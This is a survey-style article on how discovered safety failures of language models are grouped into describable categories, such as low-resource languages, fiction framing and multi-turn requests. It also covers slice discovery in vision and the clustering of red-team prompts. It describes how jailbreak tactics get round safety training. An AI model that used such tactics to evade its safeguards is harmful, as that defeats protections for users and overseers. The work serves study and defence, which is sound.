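# Turning discovered safety failures of language models into describable categories

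## What is a failure category, and why summarise failures into one?

A failure category is a group of inputs to a language model that share some describable feature and on which the model breaks its safety rules more often than usual. In 2023, "harmful requests in Zulu" was one for OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers and AI companies look for such categories because they can now find thousands of individual failures, too many for anyone to read. A short description that fits many of these failures might also help predict whether the model will fail on a new input, which a list of failing inputs does little to show.

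### Where failure cases come from

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large and varied collection. They then train it to follow instructions and give it safety training. Usually, people or another AI system compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. After safety training, the model should decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but still answer harmless ones. (Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.) Safety training uses far fewer and less varied examples than pretraining, so users soon bring inputs unlike any of those examples. This difference between training inputs and later inputs is called a distribution shift.

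Developers and outside researchers deliberately attack language models to find where safety training fails, a practice called red teaming. People did this mostly by hand until *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated it on a large scale. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts texts into classes) marked the offensive answers. The chatbot is the target model, meaning the model whose failures a study examines. It gave offensive answers 3.7% of the time, which left the researchers with 18,444 failing questions. User logs are another large source of failures. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, some of them from production traffic.

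A failure case is an input whose answer a judge marks as breaking a rule. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and judges make mistakes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) used a language model to judge refusals and checked it against people on 600 examples, where the two agreed on 92.5%. The model more often wrongly marked an answer as a refusal than missed one, so the study probably understates how often its target models failed. The failures found also depend on how strict the judge is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes deliberately conservative grading, under which many answers about illegal drugs counted as harmful because they contained procedural detail, although they discouraged drug use. A more lenient judge would have passed them, and a summary of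 the failures would have had a smaller drug category, or none.

### Why a description must be decidable for one input

A common first step in organising failure cases is to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together, and to have a program group nearby cases. To be usable as a category, a group also needs a description in ordinary language that is true or false of any single input, so that people can tell whether a new prompt belongs to it.

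*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. The test has_pattern(p, x) is either true or false for a pattern p and an input x, and the group for p contains every input in the data set for which the test is true. The paper studies wrong answers to exam questions, mostly in mathematics and health, but the same definition applies to safety failures.

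A category description should be checkable against a single prompt, before the model answers. "The user presents the request as fiction" meets this requirement. "The prompts cover a wide range of crimes" does not, because it describes a collection of prompts. "The model answers in too much detail" also fails, because it can be checked only after the model has answered, when the failure has already happened. Vague wording causes a milder version of this problem. If two careful readers disagree about whether a prompt is "subtly manipulative", they will count different prompts as members of the category and get different failure rates.

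### Failure rate, coverage and lift

Once membership is decidable, counting can start. Suppose a set holds N inputs and the target model fails on F of them. A description matches n inputs, and the model fails on f of those. Then:

- failure rate = f / n, the share of matching inputs on which the model fails;
- coverage = f / F, the share of all known failures that the description matches;
- lift = (f / n) / (F / N), the failure rate inside the category divided by the failure rate over the whole set.

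In an invented set of 10,000 prompts, 400 fail, so the overall failure rate is 4%. The description "the user presents the request as fiction" matches 500 prompts, of which 150 fail, a failure rate of 30%. It matches 150 of the 400 failures, so its coverage is 37.5%. Its lift is 30% divided by 4%, or 7.5, so a matching prompt is 7.5 times as likely to fail as a prompt drawn at random from the set.

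| Description | Prompts matched | Of which fail | Failure rate | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user presents the request as fiction | 500 | 150 | 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| The user wants a piece of writing | 9,000 | 390 | 4.3% | 97.5% | 1.1 |
| The user presents the request as a play set in a lighthouse | 4 | 4 | 100% | 1% | 25 |

The broad description covers nearly every failure, but it is useless because a matching prompt is hardly more likely to fail than any other. Using it would mean flagging 9,000 prompts to catch 390 failures. The narrow description has a perfect failure rate and the highest lift possible in this set, but it covers only four of the 400 failures, and covering the rest would take about a hundred descriptions like it. Four out of four is also weak evidence. A search through thousands of narrow descriptions will find some that fit a handful of failures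 by luck, which is why researchers test descriptions on fresh inputs. In the extreme case, a description that simply quoted one failing prompt in full would have a 100% failure rate.

How high the numbers must be depends on the use. Stringham and colleagues use coverage and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones. The fiction category's error ratio would be 150/350, or 0.43, just below their cut-off of 0.5. They stress that the cut-off depends on context, and that in medical diagnosis a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may already deserve a warning. The results also depend on the target model. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five of the 49 curriculum topics passed the cut-off for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and these held 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, only one topic passed, and it held 11.2% of the errors.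 A better model may leave fewer large categories to find.

Lift also depends heavily on the comparison set. It equals coverage divided by the share of all inputs that the description matches (37.5% over 5% in the example), so a description that matches most of a set can never have much lift there. In one setting, Perez and colleagues rewarded the question-writing model for each offensive answer until more than 40% of its questions drew one, and by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Within that set, "contains the word invisible" cannot have a lift above 1/0.78, or about 1.3, even if it covers every failure, though its lift could be large against ordinary questions. Readers therefore need to know where the inputs came from to interpret a reported lift.

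### The first categories, written by hand

People sorted failures by hand before they had programs to do it. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who had provoked language models into forbidden output around the release of ChatGPT, and used the transcripts to list 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The list helps in understanding attackers but is less useful for sorting inputs, because a strategy describes the attacker, and a single prompt may not reveal it.

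A jailbreak is an input that someone has altered to get round a model's safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that jailbreaks work for one of two reasons, and this explanation has shaped the field since.

They called one of these "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. The attacker adds a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer. The model complies because training has penalised it for ignoring harmless instructions. Once an answer has begun cooperatively, a sudden refusal would also be a very unlikely continuation, given the text the model saw in pretraining. To check that the particular instruction caused the failure, they replaced it with a neutral one in one type of attack and reversed it in another. GPT-4 then stopped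 producing the forbidden answers.

They call the other reason mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. For example, a large model learns to read encoded text, but safety training probably contains no encoded requests. The model understands such a request and answers it as though it had no safety training. This distribution shift affects the model's safety behaviour but not its ability.

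Wei and colleagues built attacks from both ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all now long out of date. They used 32 prompts from the companies' own red teaming and 317 others that they did not look at until they had collected the data. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the companies. This shows that the two ideas are good guides for finding failures, but not that they are the true causes, and Wei and colleagues present them as hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons insufficiently understood. Neither idea is a description in the sense used here, because checking whether a prompt lies outside a model's safety training requires the training data, which companies rarely publish. Anyone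 can check whether a request is in encoded text or in Zulu without that data.

### The low-resource-language category

The Zulu case comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training. Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the English originals, 53% of the Zulu versions, 43% of the Scots Gaelic, 29% of the Hmong and 16% of the Guarani. No high- or mid-resource language reached 15%.

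Their best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that got through in at least one of the four low-resource languages, which is the right number for an attacker who can try all four. The failure rate of the category is the average over the four languages, about 35%. GPT-4 failed on roughly 14.5% of all 6,760 prompts, including the English originals, so the description "the request is in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani" had a coverage of about 75% and a lift of about 2.4. Within the category, GPT-4 failed less often in Hmong and Guarani, but this may reflect poor comprehension more than caution. About two thirds of its answers in those two languages were unclear, often because it merely identified the language or translated the text.

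Yong and colleagues class the result as mismatched generalization, though they say they show how the attack works, not why. Aziz and colleagues later used the internal activations of three small open models on high-resource languages to compute a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. This direction mostly still separated them in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, but harmful requests in these languages scored lower along it and were less likely to reach the level associated with refusal. In many cases, then, the models seem to have contained the information that a request was harmful but did not refuse it.

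Whether the category still holds depends on the model. It clearly does for small open models. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, while refusal of harmless requests stayed low. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), with 100 prompts per language, Llama-3.1-8B refused every harmful request in English but only 7% in Somali, and Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 60%. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, refusal fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%.

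Other tests found a smaller gap between English and other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint effort by government AI institutes, tested two larger open models in ten languages, with human judgments overriding those of a model judge. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 in four African languages. With a single translated prompt, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu. This test used only 47 prompts, so it could have missed a modest gap. When they spread the request over several turns, rates rose steeply, but English was at least as bad as Kiswahili. Across the models, rates were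 52.7% to 83.6% in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. For these models, "the request unfolds over several turns" looks like a much better description of the failure than "the request is in a low-resource language".

Marx and Dunaiski's models are no longer the newest. Anthropic gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), and 99.53% with its consumer site's system prompt. Each figure combines seven languages, none of them low-resource by the measure that Aziz and colleagues use, so the figures don't show whether that model is less safe in low-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists, but some of their most striking numbers are the 2023 results on GPT-4. It seems safest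 to treat a failure category as belonging to a particular model at a particular date.

### What a category is for

One use of a failure category is to warn people, who can then be careful with inputs that match its description. Stringham and colleagues found in a user study that people who had learned a model's failure patterns became better at predicting when it would go wrong, although an earlier attempt to teach such patterns had not made people more accurate when they worked with a language model. Companies also write such warnings for themselves. Anthropic's reviewers noted that Claude Fable 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Claude Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise, and that Claude Opus 5 had shown a similar weakness to fiction and role-play.

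A description can also be tested, because anyone can write new inputs that match it. The Somali and West African benchmarks tested the claim about low-resource languages in languages that Yong and colleagues had not tried. Marx and Dunaiski tested it on newer models and found that it held less strongly.

Collecting training data is the use of a category description with the most at stake. A developer with 150 failing prompts can train on those 150, or use the description to gather thousands of matching inputs and pair them with safe answers. The description has to be good enough to gather the right inputs. Lemofouet and colleagues report that LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data, and that a filter built on culturally specific examples in nine languages beat filters trained on translated English. "Harmful requests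 in language X" seems to have been too vague a description for collecting data, because it left out what counts as harm where people speak X. The developer also needs harmless requests that otherwise match the description, or the model may learn to refuse every request in that language.

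## What did image classification teach about grouping errors?

Computer vision researchers were looking for describable groups of errors before safety researchers had large sets of failing prompts. In one well-known example, models trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays learned to rely partly on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The models often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis can be life-threatening. Vision researchers call such a group of inputs a slice, and they call the search for these groups slice discovery. The errors are wrong image labels rather than broken safety rules, but in both cases a model makes many errors and nobody has recorded what they have in common.

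### What a slice has to satisfy

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for a slice. The classifier must do clearly worse on it than on other inputs, and the slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person would recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. If a slice contains all of the classifier's errors, accuracy on it is zero, but the errors may have nothing in common. Clustering images by similarity gives coherent groups, such as dogs or buses, but the classifier may do as well on them as on other images.

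A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and returns functions that determine whether a pair of an image and its true label belongs to a slice. The slice "collapsed lung without a drain" depends on the true label, which nobody has when a new patient arrives. A failure category for prompts can't rely on information that is missing when the prompt arrives.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also reviewed published cases and sorted slices by cause. Some slices are rare in the training data, as African American speakers were for several speech recognition systems. Others arise because the model exploits a correlation. For example, some skin cancer detectors relied on the ink marks that dermatologists draw near suspicious spots, so they did worse on spots without them. A third kind has unreliable labels, perhaps because annotators disagree about whether a hot dog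 is a sandwich.

One way to find slices is to append each image's loss (a number for how wrong the classifier was) to its embedding and cluster the results. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because one extra number among hundreds hardly changes which images lie close together. They drew more on Spotlight, a method that d'Eon and colleagues published in 2021. Spotlight moves a round region through the embedding space until the loss inside it is as high as possible. A minimum size, 2% of the data in Eyuboglu and colleagues' runs, keeps the region from shrinking onto a few high-loss images. Spotlight uses only the loss, which doesn't distinguish a missed collapsed lung from a false alarm, so one region may contain both.

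### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino first turns each image into an embedding with a model such as CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues used versions they had trained on scans paired with doctors' reports.

Domino then fits a mixture model to the embeddings. A mixture model assumes that each data point came from one of several hidden groups, and it estimates the groups from the data. Domino uses 25 groups. Each has its own region of the embedding space (a normal distribution), its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predicted labels. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise

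Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the classifier's label, and P(j) the share of images in group j. An image fits a group well if it looks like the other members and the classifier treated it the same way. The exponent γ sets how much the labels count relative to the embedding. A value above 1 favours groups in which the classifier errs but makes the groups somewhat less coherent, and a value below 1 does the reverse. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 and advise lowering it when the groups look incoherent.

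Many of the 25 groups will contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino keeps only those with the largest gap between the proportions of true and predicted labels. Suppose 90% of the images in a group show a collapsed lung, but the classifier reports one in only 20%. The gap is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. A group with as many false alarms as misses would have a gap of zero. Domino helps avoid this by starting each group from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that compares true labels with predicted ones.

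To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the nearest phrase for a slice of birds might be "bird". Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For one set of everyday photographs, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. Domino can describe a slice only with phrases from its list.

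### The test on planted slices

Real data sets rarely come with a list of the slices on which a model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted them. They took data with detailed labels and altered the training set by making a subclass rare (1 to 10% of its class), correlating the target with another attribute, or corrupting some of a subclass's labels. They then trained a classifier and kept the case if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice. This gave 1,235 settings, of which 984 used everyday photographs and faces, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain recordings.

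They scored each method by precision-at-10, the share of the ten images most typical of a returned slice that belong to the planted one. By their count, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. They also checked Domino's descriptions of slices in the everyday photographs and faces. Domino ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first in 34.7% of settings with rare slices, 41.0% with correlations and 39.0% with bad labels. The paper's summary gives 35% overall. The name was among the top ten phrases in roughly half the settings. For the medical data, the paper only shows example descriptions.

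The 36% could be too low as a guide to practice, because a trained classifier may have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. It could also be too high, because the score uses only the returned slice that best matches the planted one, with no penalty for the others. A developer who doesn't know the answer has to read every returned slice and work out which ones are real weaknesses.

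The comparisons between parts of the method may be more useful than its overall result. Embeddings from CLIP beat the classifier's own internal activations, which earlier methods had used, by nearly 15 points of precision-at-10. A classifier that fails to notice a feature probably doesn't represent it well, so the feature is hard to find in its activations. When Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every method the same CLIP embeddings, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639 on rare and badly labelled slices in photographs, 105% better than the next-best method, so Spotlight can't have scored much above 0.31. But on correlation slices, the mixture model lost to a baseline that only sorted the images into the cells of the confusion matrix. A strong correlation concentrates the errors in particular cells, so the mixture model wasn't needed there.

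### Errors that the data set does not contain

Domino can only find slices present in the images it gets. If the test images resemble the training images, it misses errors that would appear under a distribution shift. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* by testing an image classifier with sentences.

Their classifier is a small layer that takes a CLIP image embedding and returns a label. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so they could feed the layer the embedding of a sentence about a waterbird in a forest and see which label came out. This can work even though CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues found that the offset between an image and its caption is roughly the same vector g for every pair, and that g is at right angles to the directions in which images differ. If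 y is the caption's embedding, the image's embedding is x = y + g, and a linear classifier with weights w gives the image the score w·x = w·y + w·g. Training leaves w with no component along g, so w·g is zero and the image and its caption get the same score.

In practice the offset is only approximately constant. On a task with 80 kinds of object, the classifier's predictions from images and captions agreed 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a random classifier. Its macro F1 score, which balances precision and recall for each object, was 67.9% on images and 54.3% on captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average caption embedding from the captions raised the caption score to 61.7%.

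To find slices, a person lists relevant attributes and a program combines them into sentences. The classifier's accuracy on these sentences predicts its accuracy on matching images. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on three data sets with known weaknesses. In one, 95% of the waterbirds in training appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In another, the only shapes in training were orange triangles and green squares. The table gives their results for six slices.

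| Slice | Accuracy predicted from sentences | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Green triangles | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange squares | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangles | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangles | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The method found green triangles and orange squares, neither of which was in the training data, so it can find errors that the data set lacks. The last two rows are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues count the pink triangles as a correct find because the classifier never saw pink in training, but the classifier got nearly all real pink triangles right. Across all slices in each of the three data sets, predicted and real accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.79. That seems high enough to suggest where to look, but somebody still has to check with real images.

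The method also needs a classifier built on an embedding that covers both images and text, and a person has to think of the right attributes. Zhang and colleagues add that some visual properties, such as texture or orientation, are hard to put into words.

### Hypotheses from language models

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose attributes that a classifier may depend on. It first learns a mapping from the classifier's internal activations to the embedding space of CLIP or a medical equivalent. For one class at a time, it subtracts the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones, then retrieves the 200 captions (100 for medical images) closest to the difference. For waterbirds, these captions mentioned boats, docks and the ocean. GPT-4o receives only the captions, not the images, and proposes the attributes,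 with five test sentences for each.

LADDER then checks each proposal against the images. It scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences, treats low-scoring images as lacking the attribute, and measures the error rate among them. If that rate exceeds the error rate of the whole class by at least 10%, the images count as a slice. For collapsed lungs, accuracy was about 98% for patients with chest tubes and 31% for those without. A bad guess by GPT-4o should therefore usually fail the check. But the check can pass an attribute that only accompanies the real cause. For example, LADDER reported that the classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of the others, although the planted cue was the water.

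Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER's precision-at-10 on medical images was about 50% higher than Domino's. LADDER can also use text other than captions, and from the records attached to mammograms it found that a cancer classifier was 19.5% more accurate for patients aged 70 or over. It needs good text, though. On chest X-rays, it worked better with real radiology reports than with descriptions written by a model. The data sets are standard benchmarks with well-known flaws. Ghosh and colleagues kept the data sets' names and the known cues out of the instructions, but GPT-4o's pretraining data may have included text about these benchmarks, which would make the task easier than it is with a new model's errors.

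*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from classifiers to object detectors, which also have to locate each object. It embeds the detected region together with its surroundings, because a barrel in a motorcycle sidecar may cause errors in a car detector that the barrel alone wouldn't. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups errors that lie close together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. A model that takes images as input then answers questions about each error. A language model generates up to ten rounds of follow-up questions for it and writes an explanation. The system combines the explanations into a summary of the slice.

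That last step also introduced mistakes. According to the summary for one slice of a dog detector, the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had detected only part of each dog. They found that most of the individual explanations described this error and mentioned towels and pillows only as surroundings. The language model had apparently treated the surroundings as the cause of the error. The same could happen in any system that summarises failures in stages.

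VISLIX also lets its users correct and question the slices, which earlier methods didn't. In a study with six experts who work on driver assistance, one noticed a dense group of errors involving people and horses that the algorithm had left ungrouped. The slice he made from it had a precision of only 0.32. Another suspected that snow was causing errors and searched for cars in snowy weather, which gave a slice with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. That slice had 5 false alarms and 8 misses, which implies about three correct detections, so it supports the suspicion only weakly. People aren't a reliable check either, because experts' explanations of slices can be inconsistent or biased, according to Yan and colleagues, who cite a human evaluation of slice discovery by Johnson and colleagues (2023).

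### Repairing what the methods found

A slice is more useful if it helps fix the model. Zhang and colleagues continued training their bird classifier on sentences about the failing slices, without any new images. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% on waterbirds on land and from 65.2% to 82.7% on landbirds on water, with little change elsewhere. An older method, which retrains with extra weight on examples the first model got wrong, did slightly better on waterbirds on land (58.7%) and worse on landbirds on water (74.7%). A method that requires people to label the background of every training image reached 73.7% on waterbirds on land.

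Ghosh and colleagues used LADDER's hypotheses to label attributes automatically. For each hypothesis, they built a balanced set from held-out images and retrained only the classifier's last layer on it. Each new image is then classified with the version of that layer whose hypothesis it matches best. The table compares accuracy on the worst-performing group after ordinary training, the best of five other repair methods, and LADDER.

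| Task | Ordinary training | Best of five other methods | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs | 62.2% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Collapsed lung, chest X-rays | 60.3% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| Cancer, mammograms | 69.8% | 72.3% | 76.4% |
| Abnormality, mammograms | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER's advantage on photographs is small, but unlike several of the competing methods, it doesn't need labels for the misleading attribute. Its advantage is large on the last mammogram task. Better captions, from GPT-4o, also raised the figure for birds to 93.1%.

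Yan and colleagues tested something closer to what a safety team would do with a failure category. They took eight slices that experts had identified for a person detector and searched the training data for similar images, using either the slice's embeddings or its written description. They then trained the detector for one more round on each selection. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 75.4% to 78.8% with the images chosen by embedding and to 78.5% with those chosen by description. Another round on the original data lowered it to 72.7%. A written description thus worked about as well as examples for collecting training data. However, they tested only one detector and measured it on the same validation images in which the experts had found the slices, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

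### What carries over to safety failures

The two requirements also apply to language models, as does the practice of using outcomes to form the groups instead of clustering by content and looking at failures later. Inputs on which the model did well are still needed, since Domino and LADDER both contrast them with failures. Domino needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it suits commercial language models whose internals are secret. Testing a suspected cause of failure is easier with text, because a tester can write a prompt of that kind and send it, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to use sentences in place of images they didn't have.

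For a language model, the true label could be whether it should answer a request, and the predicted label whether it did. The confusion matrix would then have one cell for harmful requests that the model answered and another for harmless requests that it refused. But most collections of failure cases contain only harmful requests, so the true label is the same throughout. On such a collection, the baseline that beat Domino on correlation slices would put all the failures in a single group.

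Vision researchers also start from a fixed set of images collected without regard to the classifier's errors. Automated red teaming searches for prompts that cause failures, then produces more like the ones that worked. A slice discovery method would easily find a group like Perez and colleagues' questions containing "invisible", but that group reflects the search as much as the target model's weaknesses.

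Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time. If 1,000 unrelated prompts each have a 5% chance of producing a forbidden answer, sampling one answer per prompt will produce about 50 failures, and only chance will separate those 50 prompts from the other 950. A language model that reads the failures will probably still find a theme. Sampling several answers per prompt and grouping by failure rate would avoid much of this problem, but it requires generating several times as many answers.

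The judge can also create false categories. If it makes more mistakes on Somali text than on English, Somali prompts will look like a slice even when the target model treats both languages alike. This is the badly labelled slice from Eyuboglu and colleagues' review, except that here the bad labels are also in the evaluation. The problem is milder in vision. Experts using VISLIX found cars that the detector had spotted and the human labellers had missed, and anyone could check this by looking at the picture. It is harder to check whether an answer is too detailed, because that depends on how strict the judge is.

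Eyuboglu and colleagues could tell that Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices only because they had planted the slices themselves. Nobody knows how many categories of failure a real language model has. Safety researchers could run a similar test by training a model to fail on a chosen kind of prompt and checking whether a method finds that weakness, although a planted weakness may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

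## How are red-team and jailbreak prompts grouped by clustering?

Slice discovery groups images using a classifier's errors. Work on failing prompts has often started more simply, by embedding the prompts, clustering them, and having a language model name each cluster. This needs no labels and works on any collection of text, so it is easy to try on thousands of prompts. What goes into the embedding mostly determines whether the resulting groups are failure categories.

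### The procedure step by step

One very simple way to embed the texts is TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight than common ones. More often, researchers use a neural network, which also gives paraphrases similar embeddings.

A neural embedding may contain more than a thousand numbers. With so many dimensions, most pairs of texts are about equally far apart, which makes dense regions hard to tell from sparse ones. Researchers therefore often compress the embeddings before clustering them. UMAP, a common program for this, reduces each embedding to a few dozen numbers, or to two for plotting, and is designed to keep each text's nearest neighbours close.

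Researchers then cluster the texts, usually with k-means or HDBSCAN. In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The program places k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every text ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else. HDBSCAN, which Yan and colleagues used on images, finds dense regions instead. The researcher doesn't choose the number of clusters but does set the minimum cluster size and how crowded a text's neighbourhood must be to count as dense. Researchers set aside texts outside the dense regions as noise.

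Finally, a language model reads a few members of each cluster, usually those nearest the centre, and writes a name or a short description.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, ran a simple version of this on failures unrelated to safety. They gave two language models half of a puzzle each and let them exchange messages. Another model wrote a free-form account of what went wrong in each failed conversation. Sun and colleagues clustered 700 of these accounts using TF-IDF on single words and word pairs, followed by k-means with 16 clusters, and had the model that wrote the accounts name each cluster. K-means assigns every account to a cluster, so all 700 were included, with 19 to 109 per cluster.

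### Why prompts group by topic

Suppose a model fails on four prompts, two about drugs and two about burglary. In each pair, one prompt is a scene from a novel and the other is in Zulu. An embedding that captures meaning across languages will probably group the prompts by topic. The developer would then learn little more than which topics the model should refuse. The useful categories, fiction and Zulu, would each be split between the two groups.

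In the first automated red teaming, Perez and colleagues averaged the word vectors in each question that had made the chatbot fail, then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with k-means. Some clusters pointed to a reason for the failure, such as questions that invited the chatbot to share a controversial opinion. These were short, plain questions, so the subject of a question was often also what provoked the bad answer. In a jailbreak, the attacker takes a request the model would otherwise refuse and adds the part that provokes the bad answer, so grouping jailbreaks by subject is less likely to show why they worked.

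Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, mapped nearly 39,000 attacks written by crowdworkers. They embedded each conversation using a language model's internal activations, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and labelled the clusters by hand after reading them. They also coloured each attack by its author's rating of its success. Because the map included unsuccessful attacks, a reader could see where attacks succeeded more often.

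*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) measured how strongly topic affects the clustering of wrong answers to test questions rather than safety failures. Clustering 1,253 questions from six standard tests by their text alone gave 15 clusters and left 45.2% of the questions as noise. Only 40% of the clusters contained questions from more than one test, so most clusters only grouped questions by their source test, which was already known.

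### Clustering the tactic instead of the prompt

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a way to remove the topic from prompts before clustering. The researchers started with two public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged, sent each prompt to a small model with only light safety training, and kept the prompts whose answers a classifier labeled harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts from users who had not been asked to attack a model.

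The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and wrote down 35 tactics, each with a definition. For every prompt in the collection, GPT-4 then restated the plain request underneath and listed the tactics the user had added, including any that were not among the 35. It also quoted the relevant passage, gave a reason, and defined any new tactic. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers embedded only the definitions, because tactics with very different names could have the same definition. They then merged similar definitions, using a similarity threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

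The definition "presents the request as fiction" doesn't mention drugs or burglary, so subject matter can have little influence on these clusters. Common themes were role play, coded language and invented characters. The researchers also found tactics that they say had not been systematically documented, such as opening with a content warning or hiding harm in humour. They used the clusters to compare collections of prompts too. Samples of 500 prompts from three public safety-training sets contained only 66 to 84 clusters each, whereas 666 known jailbreak templates contained 510. That comparison shows developers what kinds of attack the training data leaves out, and the researchers went on to build their own training set.

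The 5,688 clusters probably overstate the number of distinct tactics. LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, a total of 6,429. The combined figure is only 741 lower, so roughly one cluster in eight appears in both logs. It seems more likely that the threshold split single tactics into many slightly different versions than that users attacked the two services so differently. A lower threshold would have given fewer clusters.

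The clusters are also of little use for estimating failure rates, because the collection contains only prompts that got through and leaves out attempts where a tactic didn't work. The 35 original tactics include asking politely and fixing the format of the answer, which countless harmless requests also do. GPT-4 was instructed to look for jailbreak strategies, so it would tend to label such features as tactics whether or not they mattered. The average prompt contains six tactics, and the clusters can't show which one made the prompt succeed. The prompts also got past one weakly trained model and might not work on a current commercial model. The WildTeaming clusters are more useful as a list of candidate descriptions, each of which still needs a failure rate measured on a particular target model.

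### Adding the error to the embedding

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) embedded each prompt together with a description of what went wrong. It studied only wrong answers to questions with checkable answers.

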